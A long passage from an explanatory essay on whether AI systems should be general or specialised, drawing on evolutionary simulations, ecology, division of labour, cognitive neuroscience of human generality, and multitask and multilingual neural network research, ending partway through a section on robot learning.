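Fossils do not record how neurons were connected, so researchers have used simulated evolution to study why modules appear. A program starts with random networks, scores each on a task and copies the best with small random changes, then repeats the scoring and copying over thousands of generations.

In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small electronic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was to output 1 if exactly one of X and Y was on and exactly one of Z and W was on. The other was to output 1 if at least one of these conditions held. Both goals use the same test on each pair of inputs, which is also the rule for a stairwell light controlled by two switches.

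When the goal never changed, evolution usually produced tangled circuits in which no part did a recognisable job. When Kashtan and Alon switched between the two goals every 20 generations, the circuits developed a separate module for each pair of inputs and a third part that combined the results. After each switch, only this third part had to change, and the population adapted within a few generations. Small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on the two sides of a simulated retina behaved similarly. Modules developed only when the changing goals shared subproblems, so that a part useful for one goal remained useful for the next.

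Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, found a simpler cause of modularity that needs no change of goal. Their networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to output whether both sides contained one of several target patterns. One group of populations was selected for accuracy alone, while the other was also selected for having few, short connections, though accuracy had priority.

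After 25,000 generations, the networks evolved with a penalty on connections were much more modular than those evolved for accuracy alone. Their typical score was 0.42, against 0.18, on a standard measure that is higher when most links fall within groups of units instead of between groups. The network split into a left part and a right part in about half of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. The networks with the penalty also learned the task more reliably and adapted faster when the researchers later changed the goal.

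Together, the experiments offer two explanations for modules in brains: animals meet the same subproblems in new combinations, and connections use resources. Both results apply fairly directly to machines, since the evolving networks were software. But those networks were tiny and their tasks split neatly in two, and developers train current models with a different method that gradually adjusts all parameters to reduce error. That method doesn't penalise long connections unless someone adds a penalty. Liu, Gan and Tegmark added one in *Seeing Is Believing* (2023) after giving each unit a position in space, and several small networks separated into visible modules during training.

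Kashtan and Alon's results may not support the case for single-purpose machines. The circuits with one permanent goal were the least modular, and they tended to need slightly fewer parts than the modular ones. Modules helped when the same circuit had to serve several related goals. They might therefore help a lot in a system that has to keep taking on new tasks, but a chess engine that will only ever play chess may gain nothing from them.

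### One body

An animal has only one body and has to keep it alive without outside help. It uses the same legs or fins to feed, escape from predators and mate, so these activities compete. A deer can't walk to the river and run from a wolf in the forest at the same time. Whatever chooses between drinking and fleeing needs information about both thirst and wolves, so the functions have to be connected somewhere.

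Milinski and Heller (1978), in *Influence of a Predator on the Optimal Foraging Behaviour of Sticklebacks*, showed how closely feeding and avoiding predators interact. Hungry sticklebacks usually attacked the densest part of a swarm of water fleas, where they could eat fastest. After a model kingfisher passed over the tank, they chose thinner parts of the swarm. Hunting in a dense swarm probably takes so much attention that a fish can't also watch for birds. A feeding system that received no information about predators could not have made this change.

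An animal that has to bring its functions together can still leave most of the work to specialised parts. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, proposed that a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain acts as a central switch. Systems for feeding, fleeing and so on each signal how urgent their action is, and the switch lets one of them control the muscles. One of their arguments is that this arrangement needs fewer connections. If each of $n$ systems had to suppress all the others directly, they would need $n(n-1)$ connections, while a central switch needs only $2n$, one to and one from each system. For twenty systems, that is 380 connections against 40.

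A tool doesn't have to do any of this. Translation software doesn't have to find its own electricity or choose between translating and hiding. If a document needs legal review, someone else can arrange it. Drexler bases much of his contrast between evolved and engineered intelligence on this difference. He writes that minds evolved to guide organisms through life, so an animal needs general life skills, and its success is measured by reproduction. A machine only needs to do its task well enough for its purpose. An organism has to exist continuously, modify itself and pursue goals in the world, but all of these are optional for a machine.

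The central evolutionary argument for specialised machines is that many functions may share one brain mainly because an animal has to perform all of them itself. If so, the main reason for combining them doesn't apply to a machine that can leave them to others.

Some organisms do rely on others, and they have lost abilities they no longer need, which supports the argument. Tapeworms live in the intestines of other animals, surrounded by digested food, and have no gut of their own. The bacterium *Buchnera* lives inside the cells of aphids, and its genome is about one-seventh the size of that of its free-living relative *E. coli*. It has lost many genes for things the aphid now provides, so it can no longer live outside its host. A specialised machine is similarly useless if the people and systems around it stop doing the work it depends on.

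The argument shows only that a machine need not be general. A general one might still work better, because information from one function can help another even when survival is not at stake. Self-sufficiency is evidently not the only possible reason for breadth, since current chat models have no bodies to feed or defend. They became broad because developers found broad training useful and because customers bring them many kinds of request.

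Handing more of a job over to machines does not remove the need to combine different functions. A doctor who uses one program to read scans and another to check drug interactions still has to combine the results with what the patient says. This works as long as a person has enough time and knowledge to do it. As people hand over more of the job, some machine has to do more of the combining.

Some machines are in a position much closer to the animal's. A rover on another planet has to divide its power between driving, measuring and keeping warm, and help from Earth may be minutes or hours away. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, describes a research programme that would go further and give machines something like homeostasis, the process that keeps a living thing's internal state within safe limits. Its advocates hope that such machines would have goals of their own. Shadbolt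 considers the lack of purpose in existing AI systems a major obstacle to general intelligence. The same lack is convenient for someone who wants a tool, because a system with nothing of its own to protect can devote all its resources to the user's task.

### Ecological specialists and generalists

Species vary in how specialised they are. Koalas eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, while raccoons eat nearly anything. Goldfeder and colleagues use such differences to argue that generalists perform less well than specialists. They cite two reviews, *The Evolution of Ecological Specialization* by Futuyma and Moreno (1988) and *Revisiting the Evolution of Ecological Specialization* by Forister and colleagues (2012), for the claim that adapting to one environment often makes an organism worse in others. On this view, a generalist has traits for many environments but never the best combination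 for any of them.

The reviews support this claim less than the citation suggests. Futuyma and Moreno already found the evidence for such trade-offs mixed. Forister and colleagues, who focus on plant-eating insects, conclude that a more complicated picture is replacing theories based on simple genetic trade-offs. They also report that lineages have changed from generalist to specialist and back. The change back to generalist would be hard to explain if specialisation always won.

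Species can specialise even without a direct trade-off. If an insect lives on one plant for many generations, mutations that would harm it on other plants do no damage and can accumulate. Its descendants become specialists by losing abilities they do not use. Software does not decay this way. The part of a model that handles Portuguese remains intact if nobody asks for Portuguese, though further training on other material may damage it.

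Variable environments can favour generalists because population growth compounds, so a bad year can more than undo a good one. Suppose a specialist population doubles in wet years and shrinks to 40% of its size in dry ones, while a generalist population grows by 10% every year. If wet and dry years alternate, the specialist has the higher average yearly growth factor, 1.2 against 1.1. But over two years the specialist shrinks to $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ times its original size, while the generalist grows to $1.1 \times 1.1 = 1.21$ times its own. If only one year in five is dry, the specialist does better, multiplying by $2^4 \times 0.4 = 6.4$ over the five years against about 1.6 for the generalist.

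The generalist's advantage therefore depends on how often conditions change, how badly the specialist does in the wrong conditions and how much the generalist gives up in the right ones. It also depends on whether organisms can choose where to live. If wet and dry places exist side by side, each specialist can settle in the places that suit it, and both can survive. Kassen (2002), in *The Experimental Evolution of Specialists, Generalists, and the Maintenance of Diversity*, reviewed laboratory experiments, many with microbes, and found that the range of conditions organisms could handle generally evolved to match how much their environment varied.

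For machines, the equivalent of choosing a habitat is sending each request to the right system. Users who know they want a translation can go to a translator, even if it can't do anything else. Specialists become less suitable when requests are hard to classify or change partway through. Multiplication from year to year has no close parallel in machines, because a translator that fails on a legal question can still translate.

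Some engineering trade-offs are as real as any in biology. In Drexler's example, a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record, because both are subject to physical limits on weight and shape. Examples from ecology can't settle how often two skills compete in a similar way inside a neural network.

### Division of labour among cells and insects

Cells and insects can specialise because others do the work they give up. In *Volvox carteri*, a green alga that forms a hollow ball, about 2,000 small cells beat their hair-like flagella to keep the colony swimming, and around sixteen large cells reproduce. Its single-celled relative *Chlamydomonas* has to do both, and stops swimming when it divides.

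*Evolution of Functional Specialization and Division of Labor* (Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner, 2012) uses a mathematical model to find out when natural selection favours specialisation. In the model, modules, which could be cells, limbs or whole insects, contribute to two tasks, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. The paper finds that three conditions favour specialisation: some modules are better positioned for one task, modules work better in combination, or each extra unit of effort on a task yields more than the one before.

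A simplified case shows why acceleration matters. Two cells in a colony each have one unit of effort to divide between swimming and reproducing. A cell that puts $x$ units of effort into a task contributes $x^a$ to it, and the colony's success is total swimming multiplied by total reproduction.

| Returns on effort | Both cells split their effort equally | Each cell does one task |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating ($a = 2$) | $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ | $1 \times 1 = 1$ |
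| Diminishing ($a = 0.5$) | $1.41 \times 1.41 = 2$ | $1 \times 1 = 1$ |

Specialists do four times as well as generalists when returns accelerate, but only half as well when returns diminish, because the first bit of effort on each task is then the most productive.

Rueffler and colleagues also point out that selection for robustness can work against specialisation if modules can be lost or damaged. A colony whose only reproductive cell dies has no descendants, while a colony of generalists that lost a cell would lose only part of each function.

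Insect colonies are the most popular example of division of labour, but they often rely on flexible workers. Honeybees typically clean cells and feed larvae when young and forage when older. Only a minority of ant genera have workers with clearly different bodies for different jobs. In *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, Dornhaus (2008) studied a species whose workers all have similar bodies, timing them as they foraged for honey and protein, collected sand for the nest and carried the brood to a new home. Ants that concentrated on one task were no faster at it than less specialised ants, and were slower at collecting sand. Their division of labour must have some other benefit, perhaps less time spent changing jobs.

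Rueffler and colleagues' reasoning does not depend on the modules being alive, so it applies to machines wherever its assumptions hold. Machines can mostly avoid the objection from robustness, because an operator can run spare copies of a specialist. Acceleration is more doubtful. The scaling laws for language models show diminishing returns, with each further reduction in prediction error taking more data and computing power than the last. On that measure, concentrating resources on one task has a limited benefit. But the value of a result does not always follow the prediction error. A proof with one false step is worth little. A system that gets every step right may therefore be worth far more than one that gets nearly every step right, and acceleration of that kind could justify a specialist.

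The bodies and colonies that contain these specialists are fairly general. A *Volvox* colony both swims and reproduces, and a beehive finds food, raises young, defends itself and controls its temperature. Biology therefore supports combining specialised parts much more clearly than it supports building a system that offers only one service.

### From evolution to engineering

Evolution can only modify what already exists, and each intermediate form has to survive. It could not have produced a deer split into two animals, one for feeding and one for fleeing, that exchanged messages by radio. The absence of such a deer is therefore poor evidence that separate systems work badly. New capabilities in AI come from research and development, as Drexler notes, so engineers can start again with a new design.

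Copying makes an even larger difference. People can't copy a skill from one brain to another, so each child needs a brain that can learn many things, including how to talk. Copies of a trained model can do their work without learning anything themselves. This removes another reason to make every individual general, but it doesn't clearly favour narrow systems, because copying also spreads the cost of an expensive general model over millions of users.

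Drexler allows that we may still learn something from evolution about how to *produce* general intelligence. Humans are the only example he recognises, and their intelligence came from open-ended interaction with the world over genetic, cultural and individual history. He finds it plausible that machines need similar experience to acquire a general ability to learn. Even then, he argues, developers could extract skills from such a system and put them in more compact ones. Developers might therefore need a general learner for research but not as a product.

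Energy and communication still constrain machines, and the two constraints can favour opposite designs. Every use of a model takes electricity, which favours a small system for a narrow job repeated billions of times, such as detecting a wake word on a phone. Separate systems take time to exchange information and may lose some of it, which favours integrating functions that depend heavily on each other. A car's vision and steering systems have to exchange information many times a second, whereas a translation program and a payroll program may never need to.

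## Is the human mind general, or a bundle of specialists?

An animal's brain could do its many jobs with one flexible mechanism or with many specialised ones. It matters to the dispute over AI which of these describes humans, because people usually cite the human mind as the one clear case of general intelligence, and Goldfeder and colleagues deny that it is general.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he called the generality of the human mind an illusion. In his view, people think their minds are general because they cannot imagine the problems beyond them. His example was chess, which requires searching a huge tree of possible moves. Human memory is too small for that, so even the best players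 lose to computers.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and foundation models both approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. He found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

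LeCun answered that the issue is efficiency. He accepted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said that for most problems the person would be hopelessly slow. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, similarly argue in their paper that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

LeCun supported this with a count. Suppose the optic nerve has a million fibres, each either on or off. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer is then a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible patterns, and the number of such rules is

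$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

He estimated that describing every connection in a brain would take about $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits. Brains could therefore embody at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ different rules, which is practically none of the total.

The arithmetic is correct, but by the same argument any physical machine would be equally specialised. As with the no free lunch theorems, nearly all of those rules are noise. Storing one would take about $10^{301{,}030}$ bits, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The count shows that brains are not universal, but Hassabis had not claimed that they were.

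Hassabis's argument also has a gap, because being able to run any program is different from being able to learn any skill. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can run any program, but it learns nothing until someone installs software that learns.

Much of the disagreement between Hassabis and LeCun is about the word "general". Both accept that brains are finite, that computers beat people at chess and that people master trades their ancestors never knew, but only Hassabis calls that range general. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines generality more exactly, as success at all sorts of tasks up to some level of difficulty, and measures it separately from capability. Under this definition, a person who does every easy task and no hard one is general but not very capable.

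The scheme doesn't settle the case of chess, because someone still has to say how difficult chess is. Magnus Carlsen plays superbly compared with other people. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to judge difficulty by the computation required, and by that standard they think strong chess is fairly easy and humans are bad at it.

It remains an empirical question how well people learn skills that evolution did not prepare them for, and whether they do it with one mechanism or many. Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as an example of such a skill, which many animals have and humans cannot perform at a high level. Some blind people do learn to locate objects by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, though far less precisely than bats. Human adaptability seems to weaken outside the range people evolved for, but not to disappear.

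### The case for many modules

From the late 1980s, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve a problem that recurred in ancestral life. This is the massive modularity thesis. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had already proposed modules for perception and language, but he excluded general reasoning because anything a person knows might be relevant to it. Cosmides and Tooby proposed modules for reasoning as well.

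They argued that a learner without built-in knowledge of its problems would be too slow to survive. If an animal can choose among ten actions at each step, there are ten billion possible plans of ten steps, and an animal that has just met a snake can't try many of them. Some things also take longer than a lifetime to learn. Children of close relatives are more likely to have inherited diseases, but no individual in a small band sees enough births to discover the pattern. Natural selection, which acts over thousands of generations, can still produce an aversion to mating with the people one grew up with.

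Cosmides tested the thesis in 1989 with a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In its usual form, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "if a card has a vowel, it has an even number on the back". The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. To check the rule, they must turn over A and 7, but typically fewer than a quarter choose exactly those two. Cosmides gave the puzzle a social setting, in which only men with a facial tattoo had earned the right to eat cassava root. About three-quarters of people then correctly chose to check the man who was eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. She concluded that people have a special mechanism for detecting cheats.

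Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto disputed this in 1995. They found that people did similarly well with rules unrelated to cheating when the story drew attention to the case that would break the rule. People may therefore solve the cassava version with the same processes they use to understand any conversation.

The argument from speed is convincing against a learner with no assumptions, but such a learner would fail anyway, for the reasons the no free lunch theorems give. It doesn't follow that a learner needs hundreds of separate sets of assumptions. A few broad ones might be enough for much of ancestral life, for example that pain is bad, that similar things behave alike and that successful people are worth copying. Broad assumptions would also help explain how people learn to read and drive, which no ancestor needed to do.

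### Brain regions with one job

Brain scans offer more direct evidence for specialisation. In 1997 the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher and two colleagues described a small region towards the back of the brain, which they named the fusiform face area, that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Researchers have since identified regions that respond to places and to bodies, and *An optimized solution for face recognition* (Michalowski, 2022) lists others for written words, singing and understanding language. Brain damage provides further evidence that language is specialised, because some people who have lost almost all ability to use or understand sentences can still do arithmetic and play chess.

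The brain region for written words is a problem for massive modularity. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read, so evolution cannot have built a reading module. Practice must create the region as a child learns to read. A brain can therefore have a region dedicated to a task without having evolved a mechanism for it, and other regions might also depend heavily on experience.

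Neuroscientists also disagree about whether face regions use methods specific to faces or process faces the same way the brain processes all other objects. People tell noses or eyes apart best when they see them in a whole, upright face, which supports the first theory. Recordings from macaques suggest that both theories are partly right. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that face cells start with a general code, which is good for detecting a face, and then switch within about 20 milliseconds to a code that only works for telling faces apart.

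### The g factor

The best-known evidence for a general mind comes from test scores. People who do better than average at one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do better at others, such as arithmetic or mentally rotating shapes. The English psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in schoolchildren's results in 1904 and attributed it to a single general intelligence, now called *g*.

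His model treats each score as a mixture of general ability and something specific to the test. For test $i$, with scores put on a common scale,

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading, or how strongly it depends on $g$, and $e_i$ is the specific part. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test with a loading of 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.48. Statisticians estimate the loadings from the correlations. In human data, a single factor of this kind can account for more than 30% of the variation in scores, according to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*.

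The correlations are among the most reliable findings in psychology, but they do not require a general mechanism. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small, independent processes could produce them. Suppose the mind has 100 such processes, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests share about 25 processes, which gives a correlation of $25/50 = 0.5$ even though this mind has no general mechanism. Good health or schooling could also raise many separate abilities together.

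Besides, *g* describes differences between people. If everyone had an identical, perfectly general learning mechanism, it would not contribute to differences in test scores, so the scores would not reveal it. The *g* factor is therefore compatible with a bundle of specialists, and people could have general minds even if there were no *g* factor.

### Looking for *g* in animals

If a general factor also exists in other animals, schooling cannot be its only cause. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence for one in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and found studies of rodents and primates consistent with it. For example, in *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave a wide range of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. The monkeys' results fitted a general factor, but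 it explained only a small part of the variation in each task.

A less favourable result came in 2020, when Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only about 0.19. They also warned that the usual statistical methods can produce a general factor where there is none. Burkart and her co-authors had themselves said that a statistical factor in animals needs further tests before anyone can call it general intelligence.

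Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world and much better than both apes on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues argued that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead in both. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers. Older children outdo any ape at physical problems too, so children could be using their early social skills to learn physical ones from other people.

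Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik favour an explanation of this sort. General intelligence is an evolutionary puzzle because it seems to need a large brain, which uses a lot of energy, while a specialised mechanism could solve a recurring problem with less. They propose that general learning is worth the energy when young animals can learn from skilled adults. They also divide modules into those that develop by themselves and those that form through learning and practice, which would include the region for written words. In their account, the minds of humans and other vertebrates combine both.

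### A network for hard problems

Some parts of the human brain seem to work on almost anything difficult. The neuroscientist John Duncan calls them the multiple-demand network, and they lie mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and the upper back of the brain. In a 2013 study, Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people while they did easier and harder versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. Much the same regions became more active in the harder versions, whatever the task.

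A scan shows only that a region is active, but injuries can reveal whether it is necessary. Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with brain damage. Those who had lost more of the multiple-demand network did worse on tests of solving unfamiliar problems, while the amount of damage to language regions did not predict how well they did.

This is stronger evidence for a general component than the *g* factor, because it concerns the parts of a brain rather than differences between people. But the network works together with specialised regions, such as the language regions when a person reads a difficult contract. Duncan suggests that the network divides a complex task into simpler parts and directs attention to what each part needs.

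### Specialists that share their results

If the brain contains both specialised and general parts, the breadth of a mind may depend on how they are connected. Paul Rozin made an early proposal of this kind in *The Evolution of Intelligence and Access to the Cognitive Unconscious* (1976). He suggested that abilities usually evolve as tightly wired solutions to one problem, and that other parts of the brain cannot use them at first. A honeybee can work out directions from the sun's changing position, but as far as anyone knows it uses this skill only to get around and to tell other bees where food is. Rozin proposed that intelligence grows when such an ability becomes available for other purposes.

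His main human example was reading. Anyone who understands speech can tell "bat" from "pat", so the brain must already separate the first sound from the rest. Yet young children often can't say what the first sound is. To learn an alphabet, they have to gain conscious access to what their speech system already does. On this account, a mind can become more general without adding specialised parts or replacing the old ones with a general mechanism.

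Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, describes how specialised processes in the mind might share information from moment to moment. Many of these processes run at once, outside awareness, and compete for a workspace that can hold very little. Information that enters the workspace then goes out to all the other processes. Someone who smells smoke can immediately talk about it, remember where the exit is and pick up a child, although smell, speech, memory and movement rely on different parts of the brain. Baars proposed the workspace to explain consciousness. In his theory, people are conscious of whatever occupies it.

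Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found evidence for the theory using words that flashed up too briefly for people to notice. These words activated visual areas, while words that people consciously saw also set off activity across the frontal and parietal lobes. Supporters of rival theories later designed a large test together, published in *Nature* in 2025. The theory predicts a second burst of activity when an image disappears, but the researchers mostly did not find one. They also found less information about the image in the frontal lobes than the theory requires. These findings count against this account of consciousness, but the brain still has to combine the results of its specialised parts somehow.

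### One network, two tasks

None of this explains why a brain that does many things develops specialised parts. The specialisation might be an accident of evolution, or a good solution that any learning system would tend to find. Researchers can't rerun evolution, but they can train an artificial network and check whether it develops specialised parts too.

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, including Kanwisher, did this for faces and objects in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022). They used convolutional networks, which work in layers. One network learned to identify people from photographs of their faces, another learned to name kinds of object, and a third, with the same design, learned both tasks. As Michalowski describes, the third network's training images included more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of object, such as chairs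 and cheeseburgers. The researchers did not label which images were faces or reserve any part of the network for them.

Each of the two single-task networks learned something useful for the other's task, but did much worse at it than the network trained for it. In a pilot described in *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?*, Dobs, Kell and colleagues (2019) took each network's final internal description of an image. They tested how well a simple classifier could use it to sort new images into ten classes, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. For objects, the classifier reached 88% accuracy with the object network's descriptions and 50% with the face network's. For faces, it reached 100% with the face network's and 65% with the object network's.

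The joint network nevertheless did nearly as well as both specialists. The pilot, which used somewhat different training images, put figures on the loss:

| Task in the 2019 pilot | Network trained on that task alone | Network trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Identify one of 1,000 people | 94.60% | 93.99% |
| Name one of 600 kinds of object | 57.22% | 55.37% |

The specialist networks did better on both tasks, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect, but by less than two percentage points. The joint network was about the same size as each specialist, so it did both tasks with roughly half the parameters of the two specialists combined. Dobs and colleagues also trained networks that split into a face branch and an object branch at one of seven points. Accuracy fell measurably only in those that split late, after the two tasks had shared most of the layers.

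In 2022, Dobs and colleagues imitated brain damage in the joint network to see how it managed both tasks. They found the units in each layer that contributed most to recognising faces, switched them off and tested the network again, then did the same for objects. In early layers, both tasks relied largely on the same units. In later layers, switching off the face units badly damaged face recognition but did much less harm to object recognition, and switching off the object units had the opposite effect. The network had developed two partly separate systems that shared their early layers, much like the human visual system.

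Kanwisher concluded that the brain separates faces from objects because "that is what an optimized solution looks like". The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. To show that the separation improves performance, someone would have to prevent a network from separating the two and find that it did worse. The researchers also found that networks tended, to varying degrees, to divide for other categories, such as food and cars. People have no known brain region for cars, so good performance alone can't explain which categories have their own region.

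The result also complicates the idea that modules arise because they save on connections. In the simulated evolution of Clune, Mouret and Lipson, networks split into modules only when connections carried a penalty, yet the joint network had no such penalty. However, Clune and his co-authors looked at which units were linked, while Dobs and her co-authors looked at what each unit was used for, and units can do different things even in a densely connected network. Saving on wiring may still explain why the face cells in a brain lie close together.

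How much two tasks can share depends on the tasks. In the earlier sound experiment that the pilot took as its model, Alexander Kell and colleagues found that recognising words and classifying music could share a network's early layers without hurting performance, but not its late ones. Learning to recognise both faces and objects may also lead to the familiar human habit of seeing faces in things such as plug sockets, according to *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025).

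The joint network is one system by any ordinary standard, yet it developed specialised parts through training on both tasks, without anyone designing them. Specialised regions in the brain are therefore poor evidence that engineers should build separate machines. But faces and objects are an easy pair, because both tasks start from photographs, both had plenty of labelled examples, and neither required the network to combine information about faces with information about objects.

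## Does learning many tasks in one model help or hurt each task?

The network that learned faces and objects together lost less than two percentage points on either task. With other combinations of tasks, joint training can improve performance on all of them, or improve it on some and reduce it on others, depending on what the tasks have in common and how large the network is.

### Shared and conflicting weights

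Neural networks learn by adjusting weights, the parameters that set how strongly one unit affects another. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives how fast the error would change as each weight increases. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. If a network learns two tasks at once, training on both tasks adjusts the same weights.

Take an invented network with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at 0. Its errors on tasks A and B are

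$$E_A=(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-2)^2 \qquad E_B=(w_1-1)^2+(w_2+2)^2$$

Both tasks need $w_1$ to be 1, but A needs $w_2$ to be 2 and B needs it to be −2. At the start, each error is 5, and the gradients are $(-2,-4)$ for A and $(-2,4)$ for B. Training moves against the gradient, so both tasks raise $w_1$, but A raises $w_2$ and B lowers it. If we train on A alone for one step, a tenth the length of its gradient, the weights become 0.2 and 0.4. A's error falls to 3.2, but B's rises to 6.4. Researchers call two gradients conflicting when the products of their matching entries add up to less than zero, and here they add up to $4-16=-12$.

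Training equally on both tasks gives $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. This leaves each task with an error of 4, whereas a separate network for each would reach 0. If A and B share $w_1$ but each has its own $w_2$, the conflict disappears and both errors reach 0 with three weights, while two separate networks would need four.

Sharing $w_1$ also saves data. If both tasks have the same number of equally noisy examples, estimating $w_1$ from both sets instead of one halves its expected squared error. This works only because the right value of $w_1$ is the same for both tasks, a condition that the pooling in Stein's paradox doesn't require.

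Large networks have billions of weights, so they can often develop separate features (patterns that some of the units detect, such as an edge in a picture) for tasks that conflict. Conflict should therefore do the most harm when a network is small for the number of tasks. Sharing a network should help a task most when the task has few examples of its own.

### Languages

Texts in different languages describe many of the same facts and often share words, but differ in grammar and script. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues described a "curse of multilinguality". *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that adding languages to a model of fixed size improves performance at first, especially for languages with little text, but eventually worsens it.

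Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the curse in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. They fitted a formula to the loss in each language, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of text per language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated, including $\phi=0.11$ and $\psi=-0.04$. The positive $\phi$ means that extra languages use up capacity, while the negative $\psi$ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because the others help.

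To cover four times as many languages without a higher loss in any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text, or 32% less per language. The alternative is to train four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages. The formula implies this comparison, relative to the original model:

| | One larger model | Four separate models |
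|---|---|---|
| Parameters to store | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| Training text | 2.74 times | 4 times |
| Training computation | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| Parameters used per word | 1.4 times | The same |

The larger model saves storage and text but hardly any training computation, and each word it processes takes more calculation.

Some pairs of languages help each other much more than others. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained equally on two languages with models trained on one. They scored a pair zero if the second language neither helped nor harmed the first, and below zero if it interfered. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so a typical partner did some harm. Close relatives such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it gained less from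 them. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

Foroutan and colleagues found no significant "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages makes a model worse at each one, in models with 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, always with 40 billion in English, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. With the languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages got a larger share, adding languages raised the English loss from 2.675 to 2.707. They blame any such harm on limited model capacity and the poor quality of much text in rare languages, not on the number of languages itself.

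The two results are probably compatible. In these experiments, Longpre and colleagues gave each added language as much of the training as English. In natural proportions, most of the 400 languages contribute very little text. Model size also matters, and *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) reviews evidence that the curse mainly affects small models. According to *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), the usual remedy is to give each language a little private capacity, as the third weight did in the example.

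Separate training still gives better results under some conditions. For each of eight languages, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained from scratch on that language alone with a multilingual model that was then trained further on only that language. The multilingual start gave better results at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Many languages don't have that much text, and even for Hindi and Swahili the researchers had to repeat material, with diminishing returns. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Terra Blevins and colleagues in which language models trained as separate experts did better than jointly trained ones across 16 languages. As the two-weight example suggests, training on many languages helps a language most when it has little data of its own.

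### Robots

Training data is scarce for almost every robot task because people usually have to produce the examples by steering a robot remotely. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether training on other tasks can make up for this shortage. The team trained a broad model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, combining its own recordings of more than 500 tasks with public ones. It then fine-tuned copies of the model, training each further on a single task. For comparison, it trained models of the same design from scratch on one task each. The team compared the models in 1,800 trials with real robots, in which the evaluators did not know which model was in control.

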